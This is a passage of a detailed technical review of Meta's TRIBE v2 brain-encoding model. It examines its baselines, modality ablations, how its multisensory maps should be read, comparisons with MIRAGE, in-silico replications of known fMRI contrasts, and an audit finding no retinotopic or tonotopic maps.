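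A more informative baseline for TRIBE v2 would be Deep FIR, a linear model, trained on the same 25 people and then fine-tuned on each new person in the same way. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested Deep FIR on new people both without further training and trained from scratch, but they report no fine-tuned version. They note that Deep FIR benefits from training on several people at once. Part of TRIBE v2's two- to fourfold gain therefore probably comes from the data from the original 25 people, which a simpler model could also have used.

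### New languages

Meta says in its announcement that TRIBE v2 makes zero-shot predictions for new languages as well as new people. The only evidence in the paper that could support the language claim is *Le Petit Prince*, a set of fMRI recordings of people listening to the same book in English, French or Chinese. The speech in the training films and podcasts is English, so French and Chinese would be new to the part of the model that learns from brain scans.

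d'Ascoli and colleagues do not say which languages they used, but their numbers imply all three. They list 112 listeners, whereas the English part that Moussa and Toneva used has 49. They also list 4.8 hours of audio, about three times the length of the English audiobook. The claim about new languages is therefore plausible, and the good results for this dataset are consistent with it.

The paper gives no separate scores for the three languages, however, so good predictions for the English listeners could hide poor ones for the Chinese listeners. Even a good score in Chinese could come partly from features that don't depend on understanding the words, such as the loudness of the voice and the pauses between sentences.

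## Does combining the three inputs help, and where in the brain?

Combining video, sound and words makes TRIBE's predictions more accurate, especially near the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. But on average, two inputs predict activity nearly as well as three. d'Ascoli and colleagues also interpret their maps as measuring multisensory integration, in which the brain combines information from different senses. The maps don't support this interpretation, because two inputs can each predict a region's activity even if the brain doesn't combine them there.

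### Accuracy with one, two and three inputs

To measure what each input contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v1 on only some of them:

| Inputs | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.22 |
| Audio | 0.24 |
| Video | 0.25 |
| Text and video (the best pair) | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.31 |

The transcript alone reaches 71% of the score with all three inputs, and the picture alone reaches 81%. The three inputs must therefore carry much of the same information, as expected, since they all describe the same film. When two characters start to argue, for example, the words, voices and faces all change together.

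Adding audio to text and video raises the score by only 0.01. Squaring the scores gives a rough measure of the variance explained. Audio alone explains 0.24², or about 0.058, but adding it to the other two raises the total only from 0.090 to 0.096. This suggests that text and video already capture all but about a tenth of what audio predicts by itself. The estimate is crude, because rounding of the scores alone could put that fraction anywhere from zero to about a fifth. It also reflects the material, which is mainly a dialogue-heavy sitcom. Audio might add more for a film with much music and little talk.

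TRIBE v2 shows the same order when d'Ascoli and colleagues retrain it on single inputs, with text lowest, then audio, then video.

To find where combining the inputs helps, the researchers compare the full model at each brain location with the best of the three single-input models there. In TRIBE v1, the gain reached 30% and was largest in association areas, including the prefrontal cortex and the junction of the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes. In TRIBE v2, it reached 50% around the same junction and was smaller in the prefrontal cortex. Removing slow drift lowered TRIBE v2's scores, and the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a lower score, so the higher figure does not show that the new model combines its inputs better.

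TRIBE v1 predicted activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, less accurately than its video-only version did. Words and sounds carry little information about edges and contrast, so the extra inputs may mostly have given the model more ways to fit noise. Modality dropout, which hides the video in some training windows, may also have reduced accuracy there. The 2026 paper does not discuss whether TRIBE v2 has the same weakness.

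### How to read the maps

The simpler of the two modality maps colours each brain location by the input that predicts it best. For TRIBE v2, video is the best predictor in the occipital and parietal cortex, audio near the auditory cortex, and text in the language areas and much of the prefrontal cortex.

In the other map, the text-only score sets the amount of red at each location, the audio-only score the amount of green, and the video-only score the amount of blue. Yellow means that text and audio both predict the location well, magenta means text and video, and cyan means audio and video. d'Ascoli and colleagues report yellow in the superior temporal lobe, and cyan in the visual cortex and the hippocampus, a deep region important for memory. They call the differences between the four participants' maps "subtle but meaningful", but do not report checking whether a person's map stays the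 same from one half of the recordings to the other.

The colours also depend on how the researchers process the scores. For TRIBE v1, they subtracted the smallest of the three scores from all of them. Scores of 0.30 for text, 0.28 for audio and 0.10 for video become 0.20, 0.18 and 0, which gives yellow. If all three scores are 0.30, they all become 0 and the location turns black. Regions that all three inputs predict equally well therefore appear black, even though they are natural candidates for combining the inputs. For TRIBE v2, the researchers normalised the saturation to make the colours easier to read, so a vivid colour doesn't necessarily mean a large difference between the scores.

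### Retraining and masking

The single-input scores in TRIBE v2's overlay come from models retrained on one input each, so they measure how well each input can predict brain responses by itself. For TRIBE v1's maps, d'Ascoli and colleagues instead took the complete trained model and masked two of its inputs with zeros. This measures how much that particular model gets from the remaining input, which may be less than a retrained model would get, because the complete model's weights are a compromise between many combinations of inputs.

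In the parietal cortex, text predominates in large parts of the TRIBE v1 map, while video predominates in the TRIBE v2 map. The difference in method may be one reason, and another may be that the TRIBE v1 map shows only one participant.

Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf (2026), in *MIRAGE*, which presents the rival model of that name, use masking in the opposite way. They replace one input at a time with a learned placeholder and keep the other two. Each parcel then gets the colour of the input whose removal lowers the score most. (The colours differ from TRIBE's: red is vision, blue is audio and green is text.)

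Removing one input can give a very different picture from keeping only one. Suppose that text and audio carry exactly the same information about a region, and that the full model scores 0.32 there:

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only this input | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Score without this input | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Drop caused by removing it | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

TRIBE's overlay would show this region in yellow, which marks text and audio. MIRAGE's map would label it as visual, because either of the duplicate inputs can replace the other. But on real data the two models' maps look broadly alike, with vision at the back of the brain, audio around the auditory cortex and text in the language areas, so this layout does not seem to depend on the method.

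### Do the maps show multisensory integration?

TRIBE v2's overlay uses only the scores of three separate single-input models, not the model that receives all three inputs. D'Ascoli and colleagues say its mixing of colours "quantifies multisensory integration", but a region can be bright yellow even if combining text and audio does not improve its prediction.

Yellow is weak evidence of multisensory integration in any case, because the viewers heard the words rather than read them, so text and audio both describe what they heard. Zhao, Xu and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, where a transcript derived from the soundtrack is "not an independent sensory channel".

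The text input can predict responses to sound without using the meaning of the words. The input is zero when nobody speaks, so it indicates when the auditory cortex should be responding to a voice. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) cites findings that acoustic properties and word rate account for a substantial part of what speech and language models predict in the brain.

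Word rate probably does not fully explain TRIBE's scores. The text-only version of TRIBE v1 kept scoring higher as Llama received more of the preceding dialogue, up to 1,024 words, and longer context does not change the number of words per second. Some of this improvement could still come from slow drift in TRIBE v1's recordings.

Sound and picture also carry overlapping information. Traffic noise usually accompanies a street scene, so a soundtrack can predict activity in the visual cortex even if the sound has no effect there. Participants in the BOLD Moments dataset watched the clips in silence, so any success in predicting their responses from features of the soundtrack cannot be due to hearing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues therefore do not count such predictions as evidence of sensory integration. TRIBE v2's overlay is even yellow in parts of the ventricles, which have no neurons.

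The gain over the best single-input model is better evidence, since it at least involves the combined model. But simple addition can produce such a gain too. The signal at one vertex comes from a great many neurons. Suppose that some respond only to sound and others only to sight, and that the two groups contribute independent signals of equal variance. Perfect predictions of one signal and of the sum then correlate with the recording in the ratio

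$$\frac{r_{\text{both}}}{r_{\text{one}}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

The combined model's correlation is 41% higher than a single-input model's, even though no neuron receives both kinds of input. Noise in the recording lowers both correlations but doesn't change their ratio. With three independent groups of neurons, the gain would be 73%. Adding separate responses together could therefore produce TRIBE v2's gain of up to 50%.

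The full model also receives more input than a single-input model, with 1,152 numbers per half-second from three pretrained networks instead of 384 from one. Adding a second video network to the video-only model might also raise its score, without adding another sense.

### Telling the explanations apart

Variance partitioning can show how much two inputs duplicate each other. Wendy de Heer and colleagues established the method in 2017, and *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) gives the formulas for two sets of features, $A$ and $B$:

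$$R^2_{\text{unique}(A)} = R^2_{A,B} - R^2_B$$

$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B}$$

The method uses the $R^2$ (the share of variance a model accounts for) of one model for each input and one model for both. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that it also works with nonlinear models, using audio and semantic features. If a yellow region had a large shared part and almost no part unique to text, duplication would explain its colour. TRIBE v1's average scores give about 0.028 unique to text, 0.042 unique to video and 0.021 shared, but a useful analysis would calculate these values separately at every location.

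Another approach is to remove one input's information from a multimodal network's features before predicting the brain. In *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) did this for people watching films and found that accuracy fell more without the video features than without the speech features. They removed the information from the network's features rather than from the brain recordings because the removal is harder to estimate in noisier data.

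Neither method rules out the possibility that the effects of the three inputs simply add together. To test this, researchers could train three separate transformers, one per input, and sum their predictions. If the ordinary TRIBE v2 did better than this sum, that would be some evidence that the response to one input depends on another. To test whether added capacity explains the gain, they could replace the audio network with a second video network and see whether the score rises just as much. d'Ascoli and colleagues report neither control.

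An experiment that varied sight and sound separately would provide more direct evidence of integration, because the two nearly always agree in ordinary films. It could present the same scenes in four ways: picture only, sound only, both together, and picture with a mismatched soundtrack. Integration would be a much more plausible explanation if a region's response to the matching pair differed from what its responses to picture and sound alone would predict, and if the mismatched soundtrack changed that response.

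### One multimodal network instead of three

TRIBE processes video, audio and text in separate pretrained networks and first relates them to one another in its own transformer. MIRAGE instead takes its features from a single network, Qwen3-Omni, which processes text, sound and pictures together, so the features already reflect interactions between the inputs.

The rest of MIRAGE resembles TRIBE v1, except that MIRAGE learns how much to use each of Qwen's 48 layers instead of averaging them in fixed groups.

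Gokce and colleagues trained MIRAGE on the Algonauts data and scored it on the competition's own test sets, so its results are comparable with TRIBE v1's. The first four rows show simpler models that use Qwen's features in fixed combinations:

| Model | New season of *Friends* | Six unfamiliar films |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, inputs processed separately | 0.204 | 0.104 |
| Linear, inputs processed together | 0.223 | 0.134 |
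| Transformer, inputs processed separately | 0.282 | 0.174 |
| Transformer, inputs processed together | 0.291 | 0.195 |
| MIRAGE, one model | 0.310 | 0.217 |
| MIRAGE, average of 15 models | 0.323 | 0.227 |
| TRIBE v1, average of 1,000 models | 0.320 | 0.215 |

Processing the inputs together helps in every comparison. On the six films, it raises the linear model's score by 0.030 and the transformer's by 0.021. Replacing the linear model with the transformer adds two to three times as much, 0.061 to 0.070. These scores contradict the paper's conclusion that the choice of fusion "matters more than the capacity of the readout".

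The comparison does not isolate the effect of fusion either. In the separate condition, the picture and sound features come only from Qwen's input encoders, while in the combined condition they have also passed through its large language module. Running the picture through that module without sound or words would show how much of the gain comes from the extra processing.

A single TRIBE v1 model, which uses three separate networks, scores 0.196 on the six films, about the same as the plain transformer with Qwen's combined features (0.195). MIRAGE outscores TRIBE v1 only when it also learns how to weight the layers, so using a natively multimodal network does not by itself explain its lead.

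Gokce and colleagues also tested TRIBE v2, which scored 0.187 on *Friends* and 0.116 on the films. They call these scores a lower bound because they used the released layer for the average response without fitting it to the four participants. MIRAGE has an output layer for each of those participants, so the comparison does not show which design is better.

Mixing the inputs early also makes MIRAGE's modality map harder to interpret. Its visual features already contain information from the soundtrack and the transcript, so removing the text features does not remove all the information the model gets from the words. Like both TRIBE models, MIRAGE can also use later parts of a film, as Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroWorld*.

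In *Improving Multimodal Brain Encoding Model with Dynamic Subject-Awareness Routing*, Yin, Zhao and Cai (2025) compared features from TRIBE, ImageBind and Qwen2.5-Omni by attaching the same new decoder to each set. The decoder turns features into predicted brain activity. ImageBind places pictures, sounds and text in one embedding space, and Qwen2.5-Omni is a predecessor of the network in MIRAGE.

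| Features | Baseline | With the shared decoder |
|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| ImageBind | 0.131 | 0.221 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.125 | 0.220 |

These scores come from the study's own validation split, a tenth of the data, rather than the competition's test sets, so they can't be compared with MIRAGE's. Within the study, TRIBE's features clearly did best. The new decoder reduced their lead over Qwen2.5-Omni from 0.131 to 0.053, so much of the original gap came from how well the baseline decoders used the features.

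TRIBE may also have had an advantage unrelated to its separate networks. Yin and colleagues describe its features as "Transformer-fused". If the features came from TRIBE's trained transformer, training had already fitted them to brain recordings.

A fairer test would apply MIRAGE's learned layer weighting to TRIBE's three networks and to Qwen3-Omni, then score both versions on the six competition films. Zhao, Xu and colleagues ran MIRAGE's architecture only on features from TRIBE's networks.

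## Which known brain-imaging results does it reproduce, and which does it miss?

TRIBE v2 correctly predicts which areas of the cortex respond most to faces, places, bodies, written words, speech and motion. It misses two of the best-established maps in the sensory cortex. In people, each part of the early visual cortex responds to its own part of the visual field, and each part of the primary auditory cortex responds best to its own range of tones.

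### How an in-silico experiment works

Most brain-imaging studies use controlled stimuli rather than films. Researchers present two or more kinds, such as faces and places, and subtract the response to one kind from the response to another. The resulting contrast map shows where the brain responds differently, because responses to whatever the conditions share, such as a picture suddenly appearing on a screen, cancel out. In an in-silico experiment, researchers do the same subtraction on a model's predictions instead of scans.

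To find out whether this works, d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated experiments whose results were already known. They took them from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a project that began in 2014 and scans the same people on many classic tasks. Their test with faces, places and other pictures had five steps:

1. They turned each picture into a static video and presented the pictures in random order, for one second every eight seconds.
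2. They ran TRIBE v2 in unseen-subject mode, which predicts an average person's response.
3. For each picture, they read off the predicted signal at every vertex five seconds after the picture appeared, when the response peaks.
4. They averaged these values within each category and subtracted the average for the other categories.
5. They compared the resulting map with the IBC map for the same contrast, averaged over the participants.

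With $K$ categories and $\bar{y}_k(v)$ as the average predicted peak for category $k$ at vertex $v$, the contrast is

$$C_k(v) = \bar{y}_k(v) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} \bar{y}_j(v)$$

Suppose the predicted peaks at one vertex are 0.40 for faces, 0.20 for bodies, 0.10 for places and 0.06 for written characters. The face contrast is the face peak minus the average of the other three, or 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. The place contrast at the same vertex is 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12. Repeating this for all 20,484 vertices produces one map per category.

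Eight seconds is too short for the blood response to settle, so the response to one picture overlaps with the response to the next. Because the pictures appear in random order, this overlap is about the same on average for every category, and the subtraction removes it.

The paper presents the peak at five seconds as a sign that the model behaves realistically. This is weak evidence, because d'Ascoli and colleagues built a five-second delay into the model by shifting the training recordings.

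The paper's methods section describes the subtraction above, but a figure caption describes fitting a general linear model, the standard analysis for real scans. This analysis treats the whole recording as a sum of expected response curves, one for each condition, and divides the difference between two conditions by its uncertainty to get a z-score. Both procedures would probably highlight the same areas. But because TRIBE v2's predictions don't vary between people, only the pattern of a predicted map can be compared with a human one, not the size of its z-scores.

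### Faces, places, bodies and written words

In the maps from TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues found four small brain areas long known to respond more to one category of picture than to others. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds most strongly to faces, the parahippocampal place area to scenes and buildings, the extrastriate body area to bodies, and the visual word-form area to writing.

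They also averaged the predicted and measured values within each of 360 parcels, correlated the two lists, and reported significant correlations. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives correlations of 0.64 for faces and 0.79 for places. It attributes them to the face and place areas, but the calculation covers parcels across the whole cortex. The squared correlations imply that the predicted maps account for about 41% of the variation between parcels in the human maps for faces and 62% for places.

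It is hard to say how good that match is without knowing how closely maps from real data agree with each other. To estimate this, d'Ascoli and colleagues could have split the IBC participants into two halves and correlated the halves' maps. Statistical significance is easy to reach with 360 parcels, since a correlation of about 0.10 would be significant if the parcels were independent. Neighbouring parcels are not independent, so smooth maps can resemble each other by chance. But correlations of 0.64 and 0.79 are far above 0.10, and the peaks are in the right places, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these two maps.

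The result is more impressive because TRIBE v2 learned about faces from videos, including a sitcom, and had to apply this to photographs flashed one at a time. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, a later paper in which Meta researchers used the model to generate artificial scans, calls still images "significantly out-of-distribution" for it because the training videos always contained natural motion.

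It is unclear how much the transformer contributes to these maps. V-JEPA 2's embeddings probably separate faces from buildings before any training on brain data, and a linear model might turn that separation into similar maps. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report running their linear baseline on these pictures.

### Working backwards from a brain area to a picture

A contrast map depends on the pictures the experimenters chose. Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University avoided that choice in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. They started from a random image and changed it in 3,000 small steps, each raising the predicted response of one brain area relative to the rest of the cortex. They did this five times for each of seven areas. They used no image generator, so any face that appeared could not have come from what a generator had learned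 about faces.

The images optimised for the primary visual cortex (V1) were full of small, slanted edges, which neurons there respond to. The shapes became larger and more organised through the later visual areas V2, V3 and V4, and those for V4 were two to three times the size of those for V1. The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and jaw lines. The images for the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though Bladon and Bent optimised only still images.

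The result for the place area was less clear. All five images showed parallel straight lines, with no recognisable room, street or landscape. Rooms and buildings contain many straight lines, so the model may partly use them to distinguish places from other pictures. Bladon and Bent decline to interpret the pattern further.

Responses in neighbouring visual areas also overlap. The image optimised for V3 drives V4 more strongly (0.25) than V3 itself (0.18). The paper calls this the only exception, but in its table the image optimised for V2 also drives V1 more strongly (0.16) than V2 (0.14).

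Readers have to judge most of these images by eye, and Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced. In the face area, the best optimised image has a predicted response of 0.34, against 0.08 for a photograph of a real face. This gap is another reason for caution, because optimisation finds whatever raises the predicted response most, and that may include quirks of V-JEPA 2 that no human brain shares.

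### Speech and sentences

For language, d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated five contrasts from IBC. The correlations in the table again come from OwnYourAI, which gives them for only two of the contrasts:

| Contrast | What TRIBE v2 predicts | Correlation with the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Film segments with and without speech | Auditory association cortex, and more weakly the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area | 0.79 |
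| Speech and natural sounds | The same areas | – |
| Sentences about emotional and physical pain | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus | 0.50 |
| Sentences and word lists | More activity on the left, and in the temporo-parietal junction | – |
| Complex and simple sentences | More activity on the left, and in Broca's area | – |

These predictions fit decades of research. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is important for grammar, so complex sentences should engage it more than simple ones. A word list can contain the same kinds of words as a sentence, but only the sentence combines them into a larger meaning. D'Ascoli and colleagues count the temporo-parietal junction among the areas that process meaning.

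The contrast between film segments with and without speech is the easiest of the five. The film from the original experiment was not available for download, so d'Ascoli and colleagues used segments from the Algonauts dataset, which is part of TRIBE v2's training data. They do not say whether these segments were held out from training. The human map came from people watching a different film. The model can also easily tell the two conditions apart, because its text input is all zeros when nobody speaks. The correlation of 0.79 on this contrast is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles a new experiment. Comparing speech with natural sounds is a better test, because it uses IBC's own recordings.

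In the three contrasts between kinds of sentences, the IBC participants read French text, which appeared one word at a time in the sentence and word-list task. For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues translated the text into English and had a synthetic voice read it aloud. According to the paper, the predicted response to a sentence starts in the primary auditory cortex after three seconds and then spreads to the language areas. That is right for a listener, but a person reading silently would first show a response in the visual cortex.

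Subtracting one condition from the other removes much of this mismatch, since both use the same synthetic voice. But the voice gives a sentence a melody that it may not give a list of words, so the model could respond to intonation as well as meaning. Translation can also make a complex French sentence simpler in English, or the reverse. Agreement despite these changes would suggest that the model has learned something general about sentences, while disagreement could come from either the model or the altered stimuli.

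The analysis of the language maps is also hard to follow. d'Ascoli and colleagues say they convolved the model's predicted fMRI signal with the standard blood-response curve. Researchers normally apply that curve to the timing of the stimuli to work out what signal to expect. Applying it to the predictions would delay and blur a signal that is already slow. The wording may be a slip, since the team used a common software package with its default settings.

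The assessment of the language results relies largely on visual comparison. The paper describes "striking qualitative agreement", but for emotional and physical pain the reported correlation of 0.50 corresponds to only a quarter of the variation between parcels. d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested the model on only some of IBC's experiments. They do not explain how they chose them, and they report no contrast on which the model failed, so tests by other researchers are especially useful.

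### Bubble charts and surface charts

In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (September 2026), Erfan Nasirzadeh Orang and Zack While of Youngstown State University tested TRIBE v2 on charts, which are very different from films and photographs. They repeated part of a 2018 study by Walden and colleagues, in which 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about charts while lying in a scanner. Some were bubble charts, which show each data point as a separate disc, and others were surface charts, which show the same data as a three-dimensional landscape.

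There were two experiments, one with colour charts and one with greyscale charts, and each had 60 matched pairs. Nasirzadeh Orang and While turned every chart into a three-second silent video, took the first predicted time step, and subtracted the prediction for the bubble chart from the prediction for its surface chart. They averaged the differences over the 60 pairs. Then they checked each cortical region where Walden and colleagues had reported an effect, to see whether the model favoured the same kind of chart:

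| Experiment | Region | Stronger in people | Model, surface minus bubble | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.056 | Yes |
| Colour | Right fusiform | Surface | +0.041 | Yes |
| Colour | Left fusiform | Surface | +0.019 | Yes |
| Colour | Left inferior lateral occipital | Surface | −0.030 | No |
| Colour | Left superior parietal | Bubble | +0.038 | No |
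| Colour | Left middle frontal | Bubble | −0.011 | Yes |
| Colour | Right anterior cingulate | Bubble | −0.017 | Yes |
| Colour | Right precentral | Bubble | −0.021 | Yes |
| Colour | Left occipital pole | Bubble | −0.087 | Yes |
| Greyscale | Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.142 | Yes |
| Greyscale | Right fusiform | Surface | +0.095 | Yes |
| Greyscale | Left middle frontal | Surface | +0.012 | Yes |
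| Greyscale | Right superior frontal | Surface | −0.011 | No |
| Greyscale | Right cuneus | Bubble | −0.049 | Yes |

The model had the right direction for 7 of 9 effects with colour charts and 4 of 5 with greyscale charts, or 11 of 14 in all. A coin toss for each effect would do at least this well with a probability of

$$\frac{\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = \frac{364+91+14+1}{16{,}384} \approx 0.029$$

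Coin flips would produce such a result about 3% of the time if the 14 effects were independent. The true probability is probably higher, because three of the regions appear in both experiments and neighbouring regions tend to respond together. Coin flipping is also a weak baseline. A model that predicted a stronger response to surface charts in every region would have matched 8 of the 14 effects.

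Nasirzadeh Orang and While found that agreement was concentrated in visual regions. In their table, the model matched 7 of 8 effects in the occipital and fusiform regions and 4 of 6 elsewhere, a difference too small to show much. The sizes of the predictions are better evidence for their point. Most of the predicted differences in the frontal lobe are between 0.01 and 0.02, while the predicted values for an ordinary demonstration video mostly ranged from −0.35 to 0.54. Still, in the left middle frontal gyrus, people responded more to bubbles in colour and more to surfaces in greyscale, and the model's tiny predicted differences had the same signs.

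Small predicted responses in the frontal lobe are to be expected, since TRIBE v2 received only the picture and had no task. The people in the scanner had to find values, compare them and choose an answer, which engages working memory and decision-making. Having a voice read the question aloud would not solve the problem, because the model would then predict the response to hearing the question, not to answering it.

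In the left superior parietal lobule, which helps to process where things are, people responded more strongly to bubble charts in colour, while the model predicted stronger responses to surface charts in colour and, by a wider margin, in greyscale. The missing task does not explain this mismatch as easily. Nasirzadeh Orang and While suggest that the model may be unsuited to charts, or sensitive to different features of them than people are. One possible explanation is that the model has little information about position in the picture, which people need when they compare the separate discs in a bubble chart.

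The choice of charts doesn't explain the three misses either. The researchers calculated how much each average would vary with a different selection of charts, and all 14 intervals, including those for the misses, exclude zero. In the colour experiment, however, the surface images were two charts stitched side by side, and the model squeezes every picture into a square, which distorted these wide images more than the bubble charts.

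### Three maps that every textbook describes

Faces and speech engage particular areas, but the sensory cortex also has a finer organisation within areas. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, published in November 2026, Jakub Strawa tested whether TRIBE v2 predicts three well-known examples:

- Retinotopy is the map of the visual field in the early visual cortex. Neighbouring points in the view activate neighbouring points on the cortex, and everything to the left of where a person is looking activates the right half of the brain.
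- Tonotopy is the map of pitch in the primary auditory cortex. The tone that excites the cortex most changes gradually from one end of the area to the other.
- Motion selectivity is the preference for moving over still objects. It is strongest in MT+, a small region towards the back and side of the brain that includes MT.

Before running the model, Strawa wrote that the visual map should be missing, because TRIBE v2 averages V-JEPA 2's embeddings over all patches of the picture. Something like a map of eccentricity (distance from the centre of gaze) might still appear, even without one of polar angle (direction from the centre), since a ring around the centre changes the picture as a whole when it grows. Strawa expected motion selectivity to survive the averaging and left the outcome for tones open.

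The stimuli were the ones that researchers use on people. They included a checkerboard wedge that rotates like the hand of a clock, rings that expand and contract, a checkerboard that flickers on one side only, moving and still dots, and tones that slide up and down over five octaves. For each vertex in the visual cortex, Strawa then looked for the patch of the screen that best explains its predicted signal, by fitting

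$$\hat{r}_v(t) \propto \sum_{x,y} s(x,y,t)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_v)^2+(y-y_v)^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)$$

Here $s(x,y,t)$ is 1 if the stimulus covers the point $(x,y)$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The patch is centred at $(x_v, y_v)$ and has width $\sigma_v$. In a human brain, a vertex whose patch is at the upper right responds when the wedge passes there, and its neighbours respond slightly earlier or later.

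A failure to find a map could also mean that the analysis doesn't work. Strawa therefore ran the whole procedure on a stand-in for TRIBE v2, a simple artificial model with known properties. In one version, Strawa planted human-like maps of position and pitch. In the other, the visual vertices received only general properties of the picture, and the auditory vertices only whether a sound was on. Both versions had motion selectivity. The table compares them with TRIBE v2:

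| Test | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger V1 response to the opposite side of the view (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Match with the human map of direction (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Vertices whose patch lies on the correct side | 100% | 52–57% | 61% |
| Match with the human map of distance (correlation) | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.13 |
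| Change of preferred tone along the primary auditory cortex (correlation) | −0.99 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Spread of preferred tones, in octaves | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Stronger MT+ response to moving dots (effect size) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

The effect sizes are differences between two average responses, in standard deviations. To test whether a match with a human map could be accidental, Strawa rotated each map around the surface of the brain many times and counted how often a rotated map matched as well as the original. This spin test keeps the map's smoothness, so it avoids the problem with significance tests on the IBC correlations.

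### No map of the visual field

On almost every measure of direction, TRIBE v2 resembles the stand-in without maps. It predicts nearly the same response in both halves of V1 to a checkerboard on the left. The result held when Strawa changed the wedge width or ring size, or removed the audio track. The procedure recovered the planted map almost perfectly on the same vertices, so the mesh is fine enough to show one.

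Patch averaging is a convincing explanation, because it leaves nearly the same numbers for a checkerboard on the left as for one on the right. The rest of the network can't recover a difference that is missing from its input, so more training of the same design would not help. Strawa inferred this explanation from the published design and did not change the model to test it. A direct test would be to average each quarter of the picture separately, retrain the model and see whether a coarse map appears. Even then, the model might learn the map poorly from the training films, because viewers move their eyes and a given spot on the screen does not stay in the same part of their view.

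Some information about position may remain in TRIBE v2's predictions. The share of vertices with a patch on the correct side, 61%, is slightly above what the stand-in without maps produced. The timing of the responses also hints at this. A rotating wedge passes any given point once per turn but has the same slant twice per turn, so a vertex that responds to position should vary once per turn, and one that responds to slant should vary twice. In TRIBE v2's visual cortex, 74% of the power at these two frequencies was at the once-per-turn frequency, more than in the stand-in with planted maps (60%). Vertices that all responded to the same position of the wedge would produce this result without forming a map. Strawa considers a remnant of that kind possible, but also offers a less interesting explanation, that activity across the whole visual cortex simply rises and falls in time with the stimulus.

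The result for distance from the centre is unresolved. With the standard rings there was no match with the human map, but every change to the rings produced one:

| Rings | Correlation with the human map of distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, out to 10 degrees | −0.13 | 0.72 |
| Equal area at every distance | 0.47 | 0.014 |
| Out to 5 degrees | 0.44 | 0.012 |
| Out to 20 degrees | 0.76 | 0.001 |

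A real map of distance should not vanish when the rings are drawn differently, so Strawa thinks the model responds to some general property of the image that changes as a ring grows, which would fit the original expectation. The property cannot be area alone, since the match persisted when all rings had the same area. It could be the ring's width, the size of the checks or the closeness to the edge of the frame. Strawa does not rule out a weak but real map. A researcher who used only one set of rings could easily mistake such a pattern for a map of the visual field.

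### No map of pitch

In TRIBE v2, the auditory cortex responds clearly to tones, and its predicted activity falls well below its usual level in silence. But nearly all of it responds most strongly to the same tone, at about 1,200 hertz. The preferred frequencies of the middle half of the vertices span only 0.14 octaves, a difference of about 10%. In the stand-in with a planted map, they spanned a factor of four.

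Strawa checked whether loudness could explain the result, since people hear some frequencies as louder than others even when the sounds are equally strong. The result was the same with tones adjusted to sound equally loud. The primary auditory cortex has only 45 vertices on this mesh, which limits how detailed a map can be, but that was enough to recover the planted map.

Patch averaging can't explain this failure, since it affects only the picture. The audio network receives the sound split into frequency bands, and TRIBE v2 does not average its embeddings over frequency. It averages them over half a second, but a slowly changing tone keeps nearly the same pitch for that long.

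Strawa suggests three possible causes but cannot tell which is right. The training sounds were mostly speech and film soundtracks, in which many frequencies occur together, so the brain recordings may have contained little information linking particular tones to particular places. Wav2Vec-BERT, which was trained on speech, may represent a pure tone poorly in the layers that TRIBE v2 uses. Or the trained part of TRIBE v2 may lose the information when it combines the embeddings over time.

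Researchers could narrow this down by trying to predict each tone's frequency from the audio embeddings alone. If that worked, the embeddings would contain the pitch, and the part of the model that Meta trained would be losing it. If it failed, a different audio network would be the obvious thing to try.

In the test with tones, the predicted auditory responses also came two to three seconds later than the model's built-in delay implies. Strawa allowed for this by searching over a range of delays, but anyone who reads the response to a sound at one fixed moment could miss its peak.

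### Motion in the right place

Strawa compared moving with still dots and found a strong response in MT+, the expected area. MT+ covers about 86 vertices, or 0.42% of the cortex. Of the 1% of vertices that prefer motion most (about 205), roughly 45, or 22%, lie in MT+, compared with about one expected by chance. These 45 vertices make up about half of MT+, but most of the 205 lie outside it.

Patch averaging preserves information about motion because a single patch's embedding can reflect that something is moving, and the average over many such patches still does. The same reasoning applies to faces and places, which V-JEPA 2 can recognise anywhere in the picture. Strawa concludes that TRIBE v2 is usable for experiments about what a stimulus contains, but not for those that depend on where something appears in the view or on a tone's frequency.

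Strawa's motion videos had a silent audio track. When Strawa removed it, the share of the most motion-selective vertices within MT+ fell from 22% to 11%, and the effect size fell from 4.31 to 3.25. A viewer would notice no difference, but the two versions give TRIBE v2 different inputs, because Wav2Vec-BERT turns a silent recording into embeddings, whereas a missing recording becomes zeros.

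## What have predicted brain responses been useful for?

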